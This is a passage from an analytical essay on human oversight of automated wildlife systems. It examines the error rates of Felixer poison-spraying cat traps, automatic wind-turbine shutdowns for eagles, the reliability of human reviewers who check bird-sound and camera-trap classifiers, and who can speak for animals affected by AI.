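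3. It doesn't block the bottom beam for longer than the legs of a walking cat would. This helps to exclude quolls, native carnivores about the size of a cat but with shorter legs.
4. It moves at about the speed of a cat or fox.

Anyone can understand these rules, but the exact limits are harder to obtain. *Felixer™ Grooming Traps For Mesoscale Feral Cat Control* (Chambers, Wayne and colleagues, 2023) describes the algorithm as proprietary. Operators can choose a "conservative" mode, which applies stricter tests than "standard" mode and so produces fewer false positives but misses more cats.

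Newer Felixer models add a camera with AI that recognises cats. According to PestSmart's *Felixer grooming traps* (2020), the camera works together with the LiDAR sensors.

Before loading any poison, operators can run a Felixer in photo-only mode, in which it applies the same tests and records when it would have fired, without releasing poison. A permit for one early trial required two weeks of this. Reardon-Smith reports that rangers generally continue for several months, until the device stops classifying other animals as cats. At one site run by Bush Heritage, a conservation organisation, the risk assessment and permits took twelve months, according to Hall (2023).

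A Felixer also takes a photograph whenever something crosses a beam, so managers can review both its firings and the cats it missed. However, even with two extra cameras beside each device, Wayne, Chambers and colleagues (2023), in *Felixer™ grooming trap trial, 2020–23*, could not identify the animal in 10% of detections in Western Australian forest, and found nothing that explained the trigger in another 5% of the records.

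### What zero errors in 1,024 passes can show

The best-known field trial took place in 2018, before the Felixer had an AI camera. In *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats*, Moseby, McGregor and Read report placing 20 Felixers in a fenced desert paddock of 26 square kilometres in South Australia for six weeks. Cats passed the devices 43 times, and the devices fired on 33 of those passes. They never fired during 1,024 other passes. The estimated cat population fell from about 48 to 17.

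This is an impressive result, but it doesn't establish an error rate of zero. As with the 18 test examples for the UK mammal model, we can calculate the largest error rate $p$ that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{1024} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{1024} \approx 0.3\%$$

If the true rate were 0.3%, a repeat of the trial would spray about three animals or objects by mistake.

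The limit for animals is higher still. Of the 1,024 passes, 201 were by vehicles, 30 were by people and 246 were by something reviewers couldn't identify with confidence. The other 547 were by identified animals, which raises the limit to about 0.5%. For the burrowing bettong, a small marsupial that passed 165 times, the limit is 1.8%. These figures assume that the passes were independent, but two of the 20 devices recorded 78% of the birds, many of which repeatedly stood in front of the sensors.

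Moseby and colleagues aimed for an error rate below 5%, and the trial comfortably supports a rate that low. It provides no evidence about koalas, because there were none in the paddock. Another reason for trials elsewhere is that one of the three researchers, John Read, had directed the device's manufacture, although the paper declares no conflict of interest.

### Errors in other habitats

When people began using Felixers outside the desert, rangers and ecologists started recording mistakes. Reardon-Smith, an anthropologist who studies Felixer users, reports that the devices have fired at koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs. She doesn't say how many times animals passed the devices, so her account doesn't show how often these errors happen. An early trial on Kangaroo Island, one of the places she mentions, had found no such errors, but it covered only one farm. Natural Resources Kangaroo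 Island's *Successful toxic trial of grooming traps complete* reports that six devices fired at 13 of 20 cats and ignored more than 1,300 other animals.

*Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* (Pedler, Read and colleagues, 2024) has the largest record, with 17,425 detections over 30 months in the New South Wales desert. The table compares it with the other published counts.

| Trial | Cat passes classified as targets | Other passes classified as targets |
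|---|---|---|
| South Australian desert (Moseby and colleagues) | 33 of 43 (77%) | 0 of 1,024 |
| New South Wales desert (Pedler and colleagues) | 292 of 1,144 (26%) | 11 of about 16,300 |
| Western Australian forest, conservative mode (Wayne and colleagues) | 31% of 80, with poison loaded | 1 of 4,296 |
| Western Australian forest, standard mode (Wayne and colleagues) | 42% of 12, with poison loaded | 28 of 3,733 |
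| Tasmania, photo-only (Rickards and colleagues) | 48% | 23.1% of 528 passes by Tasmanian devils |

Pedler and colleagues report 99.93% target specificity. This figure includes thousands of mice, vehicles and pieces of blowing debris, which are easy to exclude. Nine of the 11 errors involved kangaroos moving slowly on all fours. The devices fired at 2.25% of kangaroo passes in standard mode, compared with 0.41% in conservative mode. The other two errors were a tumbleweed in a dust storm and a bilby, a threatened marsupial. The bilby passed after staff had smoothed the ground in front of the device to look for cat tracks, and this may have contributed to the error.

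The Tasmanian result is the most serious. Tasmanian devils are endangered, and they resemble cats in size, shape and gait. No devil was harmed, because Rickards and colleagues kept the Felixers in photo-only mode. They concluded that operators would need to reduce the risk to devils before using the devices around them.

The harm from a mistaken firing also varies greatly from place to place. A cartridge now contains 8 milligrams of 1080. Wayne and colleagues estimate that an adult western grey kangaroo would need about 238 cartridges to reach the median lethal dose, the amount that kills half the animals that receive it. Eastern grey kangaroos are far more sensitive. At the dose Rickards and colleagues cite, 0.29 milligrams per kilogram, one cartridge would be enough for an animal of about 27 kilograms. In the Tasmanian trial, eastern grey kangaroos were classified as targets in 3 of only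 45 passes. So a safety assessment from a western forest doesn't apply to an eastern one, even if the sensors perform identically in both.

This also affects how regulators count errors. In Western Australia, the national pesticide regulator exempted some species, including western grey kangaroos and woylies (a small marsupial), when it assessed the false-positive rate. In standard mode with poison loaded, the rate was 0.43% for all species and 0.06% without the exempt ones. The exemption is reasonable for animals that can tolerate the dose, but a resident who hears only the lower figure won't know that the devices mistakenly fired at seven animals rather than one.

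### What the AI camera has changed so far

According to Reardon-Smith, the manufacturer added the AI camera to reduce such errors. In the New South Wales trial, Pedler and colleagues recorded no mistaken firings by the AI model in 601 trap-nights (one trap-night is one device running for one night). The older models had made 11 mistakes in 4,723 trap-nights. At that rate, a device would average about 1.4 mistakes in 601 trap-nights and would make none about a quarter of the time. The result is encouraging but weak, and it comes from a desert rather than a forest with devils or koalas. Rickards and colleagues had asked for tests of the AI version on devils.

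Reardon-Smith reports that the new model has had varying success across Australia. Users have to train it for each new setting, but some had expected a finished product. One national parks employee told her, "everyone wants the output, but no one wants to train the algorithm."

The camera may also make mistakes harder to understand. A ranger can work out why a kangaroo on all fours crosses the same beams as a cat. If an image classifier labels a bush turkey as a cat, the ranger may have only a score and a photograph to explain the error. Only tests of both models on the same species could show whether the new one makes fewer mistakes.

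### Who oversees a machine that fires at once?

A Felixer has no real-time oversight. Once someone has loaded and armed it, nobody approves its shots or can stop one. The systemic layer consists mainly of rangers, who choose sites and review photographs, and the manufacturer, which updates the software. The compliance layer includes the pesticide regulator, ethics committees and state agencies.

Sterz and colleagues' conditions therefore imply that no one effectively oversees the individual shot. The rangers do, however, have causal power over the deployment, because they can move the device, change its mode or switch it off. In Western Australia, staff moved one Felixer after finding many woylies around it. The rangers in Reardon-Smith's account are also clearly motivated. One levelled the ground with a shovel and laid artificial grass to keep mud off the sensors.

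Human overseers have less access to information about what the devices do. In the New South Wales trial, the devices stored their data on USB drives and staff uploaded it later, so nobody would have known about a poisoned bilby until someone collected the drive.

How well the devices track the reason for using them depends on the place. In the fenced South Australian paddock they did this well, because they fired at cats and spared native animals. Near Tasmanian devils, devices using the same LiDAR tests could poison the kind of animal that the programme exists to protect. The tests also don't distinguish a feral cat from a lost pet, because they measure size, shape and movement. Wayne and colleagues rate the risk to dogs as high, especially for small ones, since larger dogs usually block the top beam. The median lethal dose for a 14.5-kilogram dog is about a fifth of a cartridge.

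For tracing, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one person who understands both the machine and its likely effects. The manufacturer knows the algorithm and the ranger knows which animals use the track, but two people with only half of this knowledge each may not be enough. Gaube and colleagues found a similar risk when they applied their framework to hiring, where two designated overseers could each leave responsibility to the other. An agency could reduce the risk by naming one person who must approve each site after seeing the error rates for the species that live there.

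Testing an AI system beforehand and reviewing it afterwards can make up for the lack of real-time human oversight if three conditions hold, but current practice meets them unevenly.

Enough animals of each vulnerable species have to pass the device during the test. The Western Australian team needed at least 100 detections of numbats, small endangered marsupials, before using Felixers near them. Even with no errors in 100 detections, the true error rate could be as high as 3%. The team recorded 793 detections at Perth Zoo without an error, which lowers that limit to about 0.4%. However, these detections came from a few captive animals, and wild numbats may move differently.

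The device also has to fire using the same software version that was tested. Pedler and colleagues counted 11 software upgrades in 30 months, or roughly one every 12 weeks, so an upgrade could arrive just after several months of photo-only testing. Repeating the whole test each time would be impractical, but the devices save photographs and sensor readings from every pass. The manufacturer could run each new version on the saved data and report any native animal that it classifies as a target when the previous version did not.

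Finally, meaningful oversight requires a limit on the damage a system can do before the next review. PestSmart reports that the regulator allows only ten cartridges at a time, unless monthly servicing is impractical. With ten cartridges, a faulty Felixer can fire at most ten times before someone reloads it, even if nobody looks at its photographs. An automatic message after each firing would also help. In the Kangaroo Island trial, cats died between about 1 hour 40 minutes and 25 hours after the device hit them. A dog's owner might therefore have time to wash off the gel, but a ranger could rarely do the same for a wild animal.

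On this evidence, testing and later review seem adequate in the Western Australian forest, where errors were rare in conservative mode and the affected species tolerate the dose. They would not be adequate where Tasmanian devils or small dogs use the same paths.

### Stopping a turbine for an eagle

People can easily undo some actions that machines take. For example, some wind farms stop their turbines automatically when cameras detect an approaching eagle. If the stop was unnecessary, the operator can restart the turbine within minutes.

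McClure, Martinson and Allison (2018) tested one such system, IdentiFlight, at a wind farm in Wyoming (*Automated monitoring for birds in flight*). It classified 287 of 1,013 non-eagle birds as eagles (28%) and 9 of 149 eagles as other birds (6%). That false-positive rate would be intolerable for a Felixer, but it may be acceptable for a turbine if losing some electricity means missing few eagles.

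Making a person approve each turbine stop would probably do more harm than good, since an eagle may reach the blades while the person is deciding. It makes more sense for the turbine to stop immediately and for a person to decide when to restart it. The person can then correct an unnecessary stop, but not a missed eagle. A missed eagle may leave no alert to review, so somebody has to search for carcasses under the turbines.

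McClure, Rolek and colleagues compared eagle deaths at two sites in *Eagle fatalities are reduced by automated curtailment of wind turbines* (2021). After one wind farm introduced an automated curtailment system, eagle deaths there fell by 63%, while deaths at the comparison site rose by 113%, giving an estimated reduction of 82%. The size of this estimate depends partly on the rise at the comparison site, and that rise may have had local causes. Huso and Dalthorp (2023) reanalysed the data and found little evidence of a reduction. The system may well save eagles, but an operator shouldn't treat the 82% as settled or stop counting carcasses.

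### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can protect bad systems. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that the evidence doesn't support the assumption behind these rules, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. A rule that relies on this ability therefore provides less protection than it appears to. It may still reassure the public and lawmakers, so an agency can adopt an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected. When the algorithm does harm, the agency can blame the overseer. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, Green calls this "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms".

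Human review can make a system less safe even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose a town objects to Felixers near its walking tracks, and the council answers that trained staff review every photograph. The answer is true, but the review can't protect a dog, because staff see the photograph after the dog has been poisoned. If the town accepts the devices because of this assurance, the review has made its dogs less safe.

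Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. Defenders of oversight can question this evidence because the comparison is demanding. If an AI system is right 80% of the time, a person 90% and the pair 85%, the pair does worse than the person alone, even though the overseer has removed a quarter of the AI's errors. The review also found that adding people lowered performance where the AI was the better of the two, which is harder for defenders to explain. But the review covers people who help to make individual decisions, so it is weak evidence about a ranger who decides where a Felixer may be placed.

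A more practical reply is that oversight fails when organisations design it badly, and that they can improve it by giving overseers more time, better information and a working stop button. Gaube and colleagues largely take this position, but they share Green's worry and warn of an "illusion of human control" when people have the responsibility but not the agency to prevent harm. Better design can't solve every case, because even a well-trained ranger can't stop gel that has already left the device.

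The alternative to a flawed machine may also be worse. Moseby and colleagues point out that other species can eat large amounts of poison bait meant for cats, and that traps injure animals too. If strict rules kept Felixers out of a forest and the agency spread more bait instead, more native animals might die. But an agency can't assume the machine would do less harm without comparing the methods at the same site.

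Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before it adopts the system. The public should then be able to review that case and approve or reject it. This answers much of the practical reply, because an agency with well-designed oversight should be able to show that the oversight works.

The Felixer's approval process partly meets Green's standard. New South Wales allowed only conservative mode for the first 24 months of its trial, and tests in Tasmania produced evidence against using the device around devils. Because the process can restrict or refuse the device, it does more than legitimise it. The public's role is less developed, since these decisions relied mainly on regulators, ethics committees and researchers, several of whom worked with the device's inventor. Dog owners near a proposed site would need to know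 about the plan and have some way to oppose it before anyone loaded the device.

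## What human reviewers of species identifications can catch

Someone can usually check a species identification before it enters a database by listening to the clip or looking at the photograph, whereas nobody can review a Felixer's decision in time to help the animal. Many projects rely on this check as their main safeguard. How much it improves the data depends partly on the reviewer's skill and on how rare the species is.

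### A rare species in 100,000 clips

Suppose a survey produces 100,000 sound clips, and 50 contain a rare species. A classifier finds 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Even with this low false-positive rate, it produces 45 true alerts and about 500 false ones, so only about 8% of its alerts are correct.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of clips that contain the species, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the share of other clips that the classifier wrongly flags, then:

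$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}$$

If 5,000 of the 100,000 clips contained the species, the same classifier would have a precision of about 90%. High precision for a common bird therefore shows little about what share of alerts for a rare one will be right.

Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, review the alerts. Both keep 95% of the true ones, but Ana rejects 95% of the false ones while Ben rejects only 70%.

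| Reviewer | True clips kept | False clips kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 45 | 500 | 8% |
| Ana | 43 | 25 | 63% |
| Ben | 43 | 150 | 22% |

Review helps a great deal and takes 545 checks instead of 100,000. But even after Ana's careful work, more than a third of the records are wrong. Neither reviewer can recover the five clips the classifier missed, because they never receive them. Each also rejects about two true clips, an example of Gaube and colleagues' point that oversight can introduce errors.

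### Skill and strictness

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a detection task in which the overseer looks for wrong or unfair outputs. They use signal detection theory, which separates two things that an accuracy figure mixes together. *Sensitivity* ($d'$) is how well someone can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The *criterion* ($c$) is how much evidence they need before they reject one. If $H$ is the share of false alerts a reviewer rejects and $F$ is the share of true alerts they reject by mistake, then:

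$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.95)$ is about 1.64. Ana has a $d'$ of 3.3 and a $c$ of 0, so she has no bias toward accepting or rejecting. Ben's $d'$ of 2.2 means he is worse than Ana at telling the calls apart, and his $c$ of about 0.6 means he is more reluctant to reject.

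A manager could tell Ben to be stricter, but that would change only his criterion. Under the standard model, to reject 95% of the false alerts, he would also have to reject 30% of the true ones, or 13 or 14 of the 45 clips. Precision would rise to about 56%. To match Ana, he would need training, better recordings or more time.

How strict a reviewer should be depends on how common the species is among the clips under review. It appears in 1 of every 2,000 clips overall but in about 1 of every 12 flagged clips, so Ana should accept a flagged clip on weaker evidence than a clip chosen at random. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) likewise describes the best reviewer as using a looser criterion when the system has raised an alert and a stricter one when it hasn't. A reviewer who leans towards the machine's answer therefore isn't necessarily showing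 automation bias.

But odds of 11 to 1 against an alert still favour rejecting it. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, Ana should accept an alert only when the sound is at least 11 times as likely to come from the rare species as from whatever sets off the false alerts. If losing a true record is ten times as bad as keeping a false one, 1.1 times as likely is enough. Reviewers need to know how the project weighs the two mistakes, or they may apply different standards.

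### How well the tools perform

BirdNET is a popular program that identifies birds by sound. *A global assessment of BirdNET performance* reports that its precision ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across continents and its recall from 0.24 to 0.52. On a measure that combines the two over all thresholds, it scored 0.16 to 0.23 in North America, Oceania and Europe, but only 0.03 to 0.04 in Africa and Asia. A project that checks only precision could easily overlook this gap between regions.

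A camera-trap study of British gardens found a larger difference between precision and recall. Hitchcock, Tollington and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Accuracy and Efficiency of Camera Trap Image Analysis*, tested a model from the platform Conservation AI on 234 records: 177 of hedgehogs, 49 of foxes and 8 of badgers. They retrained it with 2,341 more images and tested it again on the same records.

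| Species and threshold | Precision before | Recall before | Precision after | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedgehog, 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Hedgehog, 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Fox, 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Badger, 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

A reviewer who checked only the images labelled "hedgehog" would have found no mistakes, even though the retrained model missed more than half of the hedgehogs. The perfect precision is also less impressive than it looks because the three species account for all 234 records, so the test apparently contained no cats or empty lawns that the model could have mistaken for a hedgehog.

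Hitchcock and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa between the model and the human reviewers rose from 0.21 to 0.31 after retraining. That is still low, though the researchers note that kappa can be misleading when one species dominates the sample.

In one proposed workflow, a general animal detector with a low threshold removes the empty images, and Conservation AI with a high threshold names the species in the rest. People then check the uncertain images and every image that Conservation AI calls blank. This should recover many of the hedgehogs that Conservation AI misses, as long as the detector hasn't already removed their images. The published figures cover only the classifier, so they don't show how many hedgehogs the whole workflow would miss.

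### A threshold for each species and each decision

The best threshold also depends on the project's goal. *Optimization of passive acoustic bird surveys* tested BirdNET on 4,224 one-minute recordings from 67 locations. Thresholds of 0.1 to 0.3 worked best for finding individual calls, and about 0.5 worked better for listing the species at a site. This makes sense because one false positive can add a species to a site's list, while a bird that calls often gives BirdNET many chances to detect it. If BirdNET detects 40% of a bird's calls and the bird calls 20 times, the chance of missing every call is about 0.004%, assuming the misses are independent.

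A single threshold rarely suits all species. *Aggregated time series features* (2024) applied BirdNET to 5,760 hours of audio from 60 sites and found that precision varied considerably between species. The researchers checked a sample of detections for each species and used the results to set separate thresholds that also accounted for other detections nearby in time. This achieved precision of at least 0.9 for 70% of species.

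BirdNET's developers provide a tool for this. A user checks some detections of a species, marks each one right or wrong, and can then fit a logistic regression, a curve that relates the score $s$ to the probability that the detection is correct:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bs)}}$$

Suppose that for one species $a = -3$ and $b = 8$, so a detection with a score of 0.65 has a 90% probability of being correct. For another species, $a = -6$ and $b = 8$, and even a score of 1 gives only 88%. No threshold can make each detection of that species 90% reliable, so people have to check them all or accept more errors. The curve also depends on how common the species was where the user collected the sample. Where the species is much rarer, a detection with the same score is less likely to be correct.

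The threshold for acting on a detection should be separate from the threshold for recording it, and the costs of each kind of mistake can help to set it. If $C_{FP}$ is the cost of acting on a false record and $C_{FN}$ is the cost of failing to act on a true one, acting makes sense when the probability $p$ that the record is right satisfies:

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

If missing a colony is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the threshold is 5%, and even an unreviewed alert from the example justifies sending a surveyor. If wrongly stopping a building project is three times as bad as wrongly letting it continue, the threshold is 75%, and a record that Ana has accepted isn't enough to stop it. As with the weights in a reserve plan, it is better to decide how bad each error is before anyone knows which project the decision will affect.

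### Looking through the rejects

Checking a random sample of the rejects, as the auditor did with the wolf photographs, works for common species but often fails for rare ones. In the sound survey, the classifier rejected 99,455 clips, five of which contained the species. A reviewer who listens to 500 of the rejected clips at random has about a 2.5% chance of finding one of the five.

Reviewers can work more efficiently by checking a larger share of the clips that scored just below the threshold. If four of the five missed clips are among the 1,000 highest-scoring rejects, a reviewer like Ana would probably find most of them by checking those 1,000. But she would still miss calls that score near zero, so the project should also test the classifier on recordings from places where the species is known to live.

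People need to check a model's confident answers as well as its uncertain ones, because most of its mistakes can be among the confident ones. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for Serengeti camera traps that judges whether a photograph contains an animal and refers uncertain cases to people. It referred 1,297 of about 150,000 test images. The model was right on 57.7% of those and on 97.8% of the rest. By these figures, about 550 of its mistakes went to a person and about 3,300 did not.

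### Reviewers' own errors

Hitchcock and colleagues assumed that the human labels were correct because two wildlife researchers had agreed on them. This assumption is common and often reasonable, but agreement varies widely between species. *Investigating bird call identification uncertainty using data from processed audio recordings* reports that when people in New Zealand identified birds in the same recordings, they agreed on 85.1% of tomtits but only 23.5% of song thrushes. They often confused bellbirds with tui, and in many cases only one person noted a species. The paper suggests that differences in hearing and concentration may explain missed calls, and that confirmation bias may explain false positives.

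When a model and a person disagree about a species, the person is sometimes wrong. In *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images* (2021), experts rechecked images where a model had confidently contradicted the human label, and most of the model's answers were correct. A project that automatically counts every disagreement as a machine error would therefore underrate the model and keep the human mistakes. Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues (2025), in *Essential tools but overlooked bias*, likewise warn that classification by either AI or citizen scientists can affect camera-trap data.

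Projects can measure reviewers' errors by mixing clips with known answers into the normal queue, but the test has to be fairly large. If Ana correctly rejects 38 of 40 known false alerts, her true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 99%, and the precision of her records in the example could be from about 33% to 90%. If she correctly rejects 190 of 200, the plausible range for her rejection rate narrows to about 91% to 97%.

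The test clips also need to be ones the classifier misclassified, because people tend to find the same clips difficult. When Bondi and colleagues' participants couldn't see the model's answer, they were right on 66.3% of the images it classified correctly and 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. A reviewer who does well on ordinary clips may do much worse on the false alerts that make up most of the queue.

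A reviewer who sees only an edited picture can correctly identify the species it shows and still accept a false record. The Next Web's *A rare bird appeared in Brazil. AI had put it there* describes an iNaturalist photograph that appeared to show a red-winged blackbird, a North American species, in central Brazil. The real bird was an epaulet oriole, which is common there. The photographer had asked an AI tool to make the picture "look better", and the tool added features of another species. Asking for the original file would be a sensible rule for any surprising record.

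### Does the machine's answer change the reviewer's?

Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people online, and each judged whether 80 difficult Serengeti photographs contained an animal. For some images, the researchers told participants what the model had predicted. For others, they said that the model had deferred to a human, gave both pieces of information, or gave neither.

People were most accurate (61.9%) when they were told only that the model had deferred, compared with 58.4% when they were told nothing. The researchers suspect that the message made people concentrate harder. Seeing the model's prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average. When the model was wrong and people saw only its prediction, they were right 41.9% of the time. They also followed the model more when they were less sure of their own answer.

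The researchers chose the images so that the model was right on exactly half, which affects the average. Compared with no message, seeing only the prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the model was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would raise overall accuracy once the model was right more than 63% of the time. The model was right on 57.7% of the images it actually referred to people, so hiding its prediction would still be slightly better.

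Volunteers who identified bumblebees had a better experience with AI. *Image Recognition as a "Dialogic AI Partner" Within Biodiversity Citizen Science* (Sharma, Colucci-Gray and colleagues, 2024) compared an online identification key with a version that also showed the AI's three most likely species and tips for telling them apart. Volunteers could select features such as stripe pattern, and the AI then dropped any species that didn't match.

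Volunteers were 3.8 percentage points more accurate with AI on an easy set of 49 images and 12.5 points more accurate on a difficult set of 35. When the correct species wasn't among the AI's original three suggestions, their accuracy was no lower with AI than without it. It was 41% with AI and 35% without on the easy set, and 59% either way on the difficult set, but these figures come from only 18 images. The comparison also wasn't randomised. The AI version replaced the older one in 2020, so different volunteers may account for some of the improvement.

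The two designs differ in ways that could explain the results. Bondi and colleagues showed a single answer on images chosen because the model was uncertain, while the bumblebee volunteers had several options and a reason to look at the insect again. There is much less evidence about professional ecologists. Bondi and colleagues tested two experts who worked with the Serengeti images, and both did better when they knew that the model had deferred, but two people are too few to establish a general pattern.

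Research in other fields gives some idea of what to expect from reviewers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, discusses a strict measure of automation bias, which counts the cases where someone starts with the right answer and changes it after wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people from the US Military Academy and the general public identified aircraft. The rate of switching to a wrong AI answer was 3.9% in one group and 9.0% in the other. The experiment didn't measure what people overlook when the AI reports nothing, which is the error that matters for missed animals.

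Expertise seems to help reviewers avoid automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the other nine used paid online workers with little reason to care about the answer. Attitudes to AI also matter. They predicted success better than demographic characteristics did in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where 2,784 people extracted emissions figures from company reports.

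Measuring only accuracy can miss how an AI suggestion changes reviewers' decisions. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that people can perform equally well with two kinds of AI support while needing different amounts of evidence before they decide. In a bat survey, this could create a false trend, just as a classifier update could. If reviewers used to reject too many calls and a new screen leads them to accept too many, their accuracy could stay at 90% while the number of recorded bats goes up.

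As a low-effort precaution, a project can have reviewers enter their own answer for a random share of clips before they see the machine's. It can then count how often they change a right answer to a wrong one, and the reverse. The project can hide the machine's suggestions for any species where they cause more errors than they correct.

### Will reviewers keep their skills?

Review works only if enough people can still recognise the species. Ammar and colleagues list "cognitive off-loading", letting a tool do one's thinking, among the risks of AI in ecology. Sharma and colleagues describe a similar worry about volunteers, many of whom record wildlife partly to get better at identifying it. If software handles all the easy pictures, beginners may lose the practice they need to judge the hard ones later.

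The case for automation is that specialists have too much routine work. Hitchcock and colleagues estimate that a person would need 756 hours, or about 95 working days, to classify the 850,870 images in their full dataset, compared with 38 hours for the AI. But some estimates overstate the savings. Bondi and colleagues estimate that a month of Serengeti images takes 302 hours of human work without AI and about 3 hours with it. The 302 hours works out to ten seconds for each of 109,000 images, but they also say that an easy image takes one second. If about 1,000 images are hard, the work without AI would take about 33 hours.

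The time AI saves helps with difficult identifications only if the organisation spends it on them. A charity could instead cut its specialist's hours and still claim that an expert reviews the difficult records. Budgets as well as software therefore determine whether AI frees experts or gradually replaces them.

The bumblebee study gives some reason for optimism, because volunteers spent about as long on each picture with AI as without it, so they probably weren't just clicking on the top suggestion. They were also told after each answer whether they were right, which many real projects can't offer. But the study measured accuracy while the AI was available. To find out whether people had learned anything, researchers would need to test them later without AI and compare them with a randomly chosen group that had practised without it.

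Until there is better evidence, projects can protect these skills with fairly little effort. They can set aside some ordinary clips for trainees to identify unaided, have a specialist correct the answers, and test experienced reviewers without AI once a year. The trainees' answers would also provide an independent check on the easy records that nobody else looks at.

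## Who can object on behalf of animals and ecosystems

Transparency and human oversight usually assume that the affected party can understand an explanation and object to it. Animals and ecosystems can't do either, so any objection has to come from a person, such as a volunteer who thinks the software has misidentified a bumblebee or a farmer whose dog a ranger has shot.

Animals sometimes resist machines. *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI* (Coghlan and Parker, 2023) describes a trial of delivery drones in Canberra that stopped after nesting ravens attacked them, and a tracking study that stopped when a family of magpies worked together to remove their trackers. These birds could reach the equipment, and people noticed what they were doing, but a hen cannot reach the camera on the ceiling of her shed.

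### The case for a human representative

One response is to have a person object on the animal's behalf. The argument for this goes roughly as follows:

1. Animals have interests that matter for their own sake.
2. AI systems affect those interests.
3. Animals can't understand or contest the decisions people make with these systems.
4. Some people can know enough about animals' interests to argue for them.
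5. So somebody should represent animals when people make these decisions.

Immanuel Kant thought cruelty to animals was wrong only because it makes people more likely to be cruel to one another. Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026) reply in *AI Ethics Guidelines* that some people with severe mental impairments also lack the rationality Kant valued, yet their suffering surely matters in itself. A Kantian could answer that these people belong to a species whose members normally reason, but would then have to explain why an individual's species should matter more than its ability to suffer.

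Representing animals often requires very little of people. A vet can take a few hours to read the plans for a camera trap and ask whether the flash will disturb nocturnal animals. The more common view that animals matter, but so little that almost any human interest outweighs theirs, would therefore be a weak objection to representation even if it were true.

Coghlan and Parker support the claim that AI affects animals by sorting the harms into five groups:

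- *Intentional harm that is illegal or widely condemned*, as when poachers hack data from wildlife trackers.
- *Intentional harm that is legal*, as when a smart trap poisons feral cats.
- *Direct accidental harm*, which could happen with self-driving cars. Volvo found that kangaroos' hopping confused a system trained in the northern hemisphere.
- *Indirect harm*, such as habitat loss from mining the materials for computers.
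- *Foregone benefits*, as when nobody funds a veterinary tool because other products are more profitable.

These examples come from a selective review of research and journalism, so they show what kinds of harm are possible rather than how common they are. Some involve little or no AI. In 2015, for instance, the government of Western Australia issued a kill order for a great white shark, an endangered species, after a scientific tag showed it was near a beach. The scientists objected that there was no evidence the shark had threatened anyone, and that nobody would have known it was there without the tag. A representative for the shark could have asked who else would be allowed to use the data before anyone attached the tag.

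People who write about AI ethics seldom consider animals. Singer and Tse (2023), in *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*, found no discussion of animals in 77 courses on AI or computer ethics. They found animals discussed in seven of more than 200 papers and books, and in one of 72 statements of principles, from the Serbian government. They must have excluded brief mentions, since Coghlan and colleagues point out that the Montréal Declaration, which came out of public deliberations in 2017, calls for AI to promote the well-being of "all sentient beings", and that under the European Commission's 2019 guidelines developers should consider risks to animals. But mentioning animals, even at length, doesn't give anyone the job of speaking up for a particular animal.

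It is harder to establish that people can know an animal's interests. Vets and behavioural scientists can often recognise pain and fear, so complete scepticism isn't very plausible. But people who agree about what an animal feels may still disagree about what is good for it. Coghlan and Parker imagine an AI system that keeps animals closely confined but gives them many pleasures and little pain. A *hedonist*, who thinks only pleasure and pain matter in the end, might approve. An *objective list* theorist, who also values things like play and control over one's surroundings, might say the animals have poor lives. On a *desire* theory, the answer would depend on what the animals want, which researchers could investigate by opening a gate and recording how many leave.

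These theories often agree in practice. If the confinement also causes distress, it counts as bad under all three. When the theories disagree, a representative should say which one they are using, because "the hens are doing well" can mean something different under each.

In *Seen but overlooked*, Giersberg (2026) suggests that welfare scientists, behavioural biologists, vets, animal ethicists and specialist organisations could represent animals, ideally together. She accepts that no human can fully represent an animal's perspective, and warns that including animals could become a "tick-box exercise" that other interests easily override. She suggests putting an object on the table as a reminder of the animal. The object might help at a meeting, but giving representatives a right to written answers to their objections would probably help more.

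The argument also depends on a representative offering protection that ordinary rules do not. A ban on a painful procedure protects every animal it covers, without anyone arguing for each one. Rules work well when lawmakers know about a harm in advance and can describe it clearly. Representatives are more useful for new systems, whose effects on animals nobody has studied yet.

### Three views of one cull

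Representatives also have to decide what they represent. Suppose an agency wants to use devices like the Felixer to poison 30 feral cats. The cats threaten the last 200 members of a small marsupial species and kill about 3,000 common animals a year.

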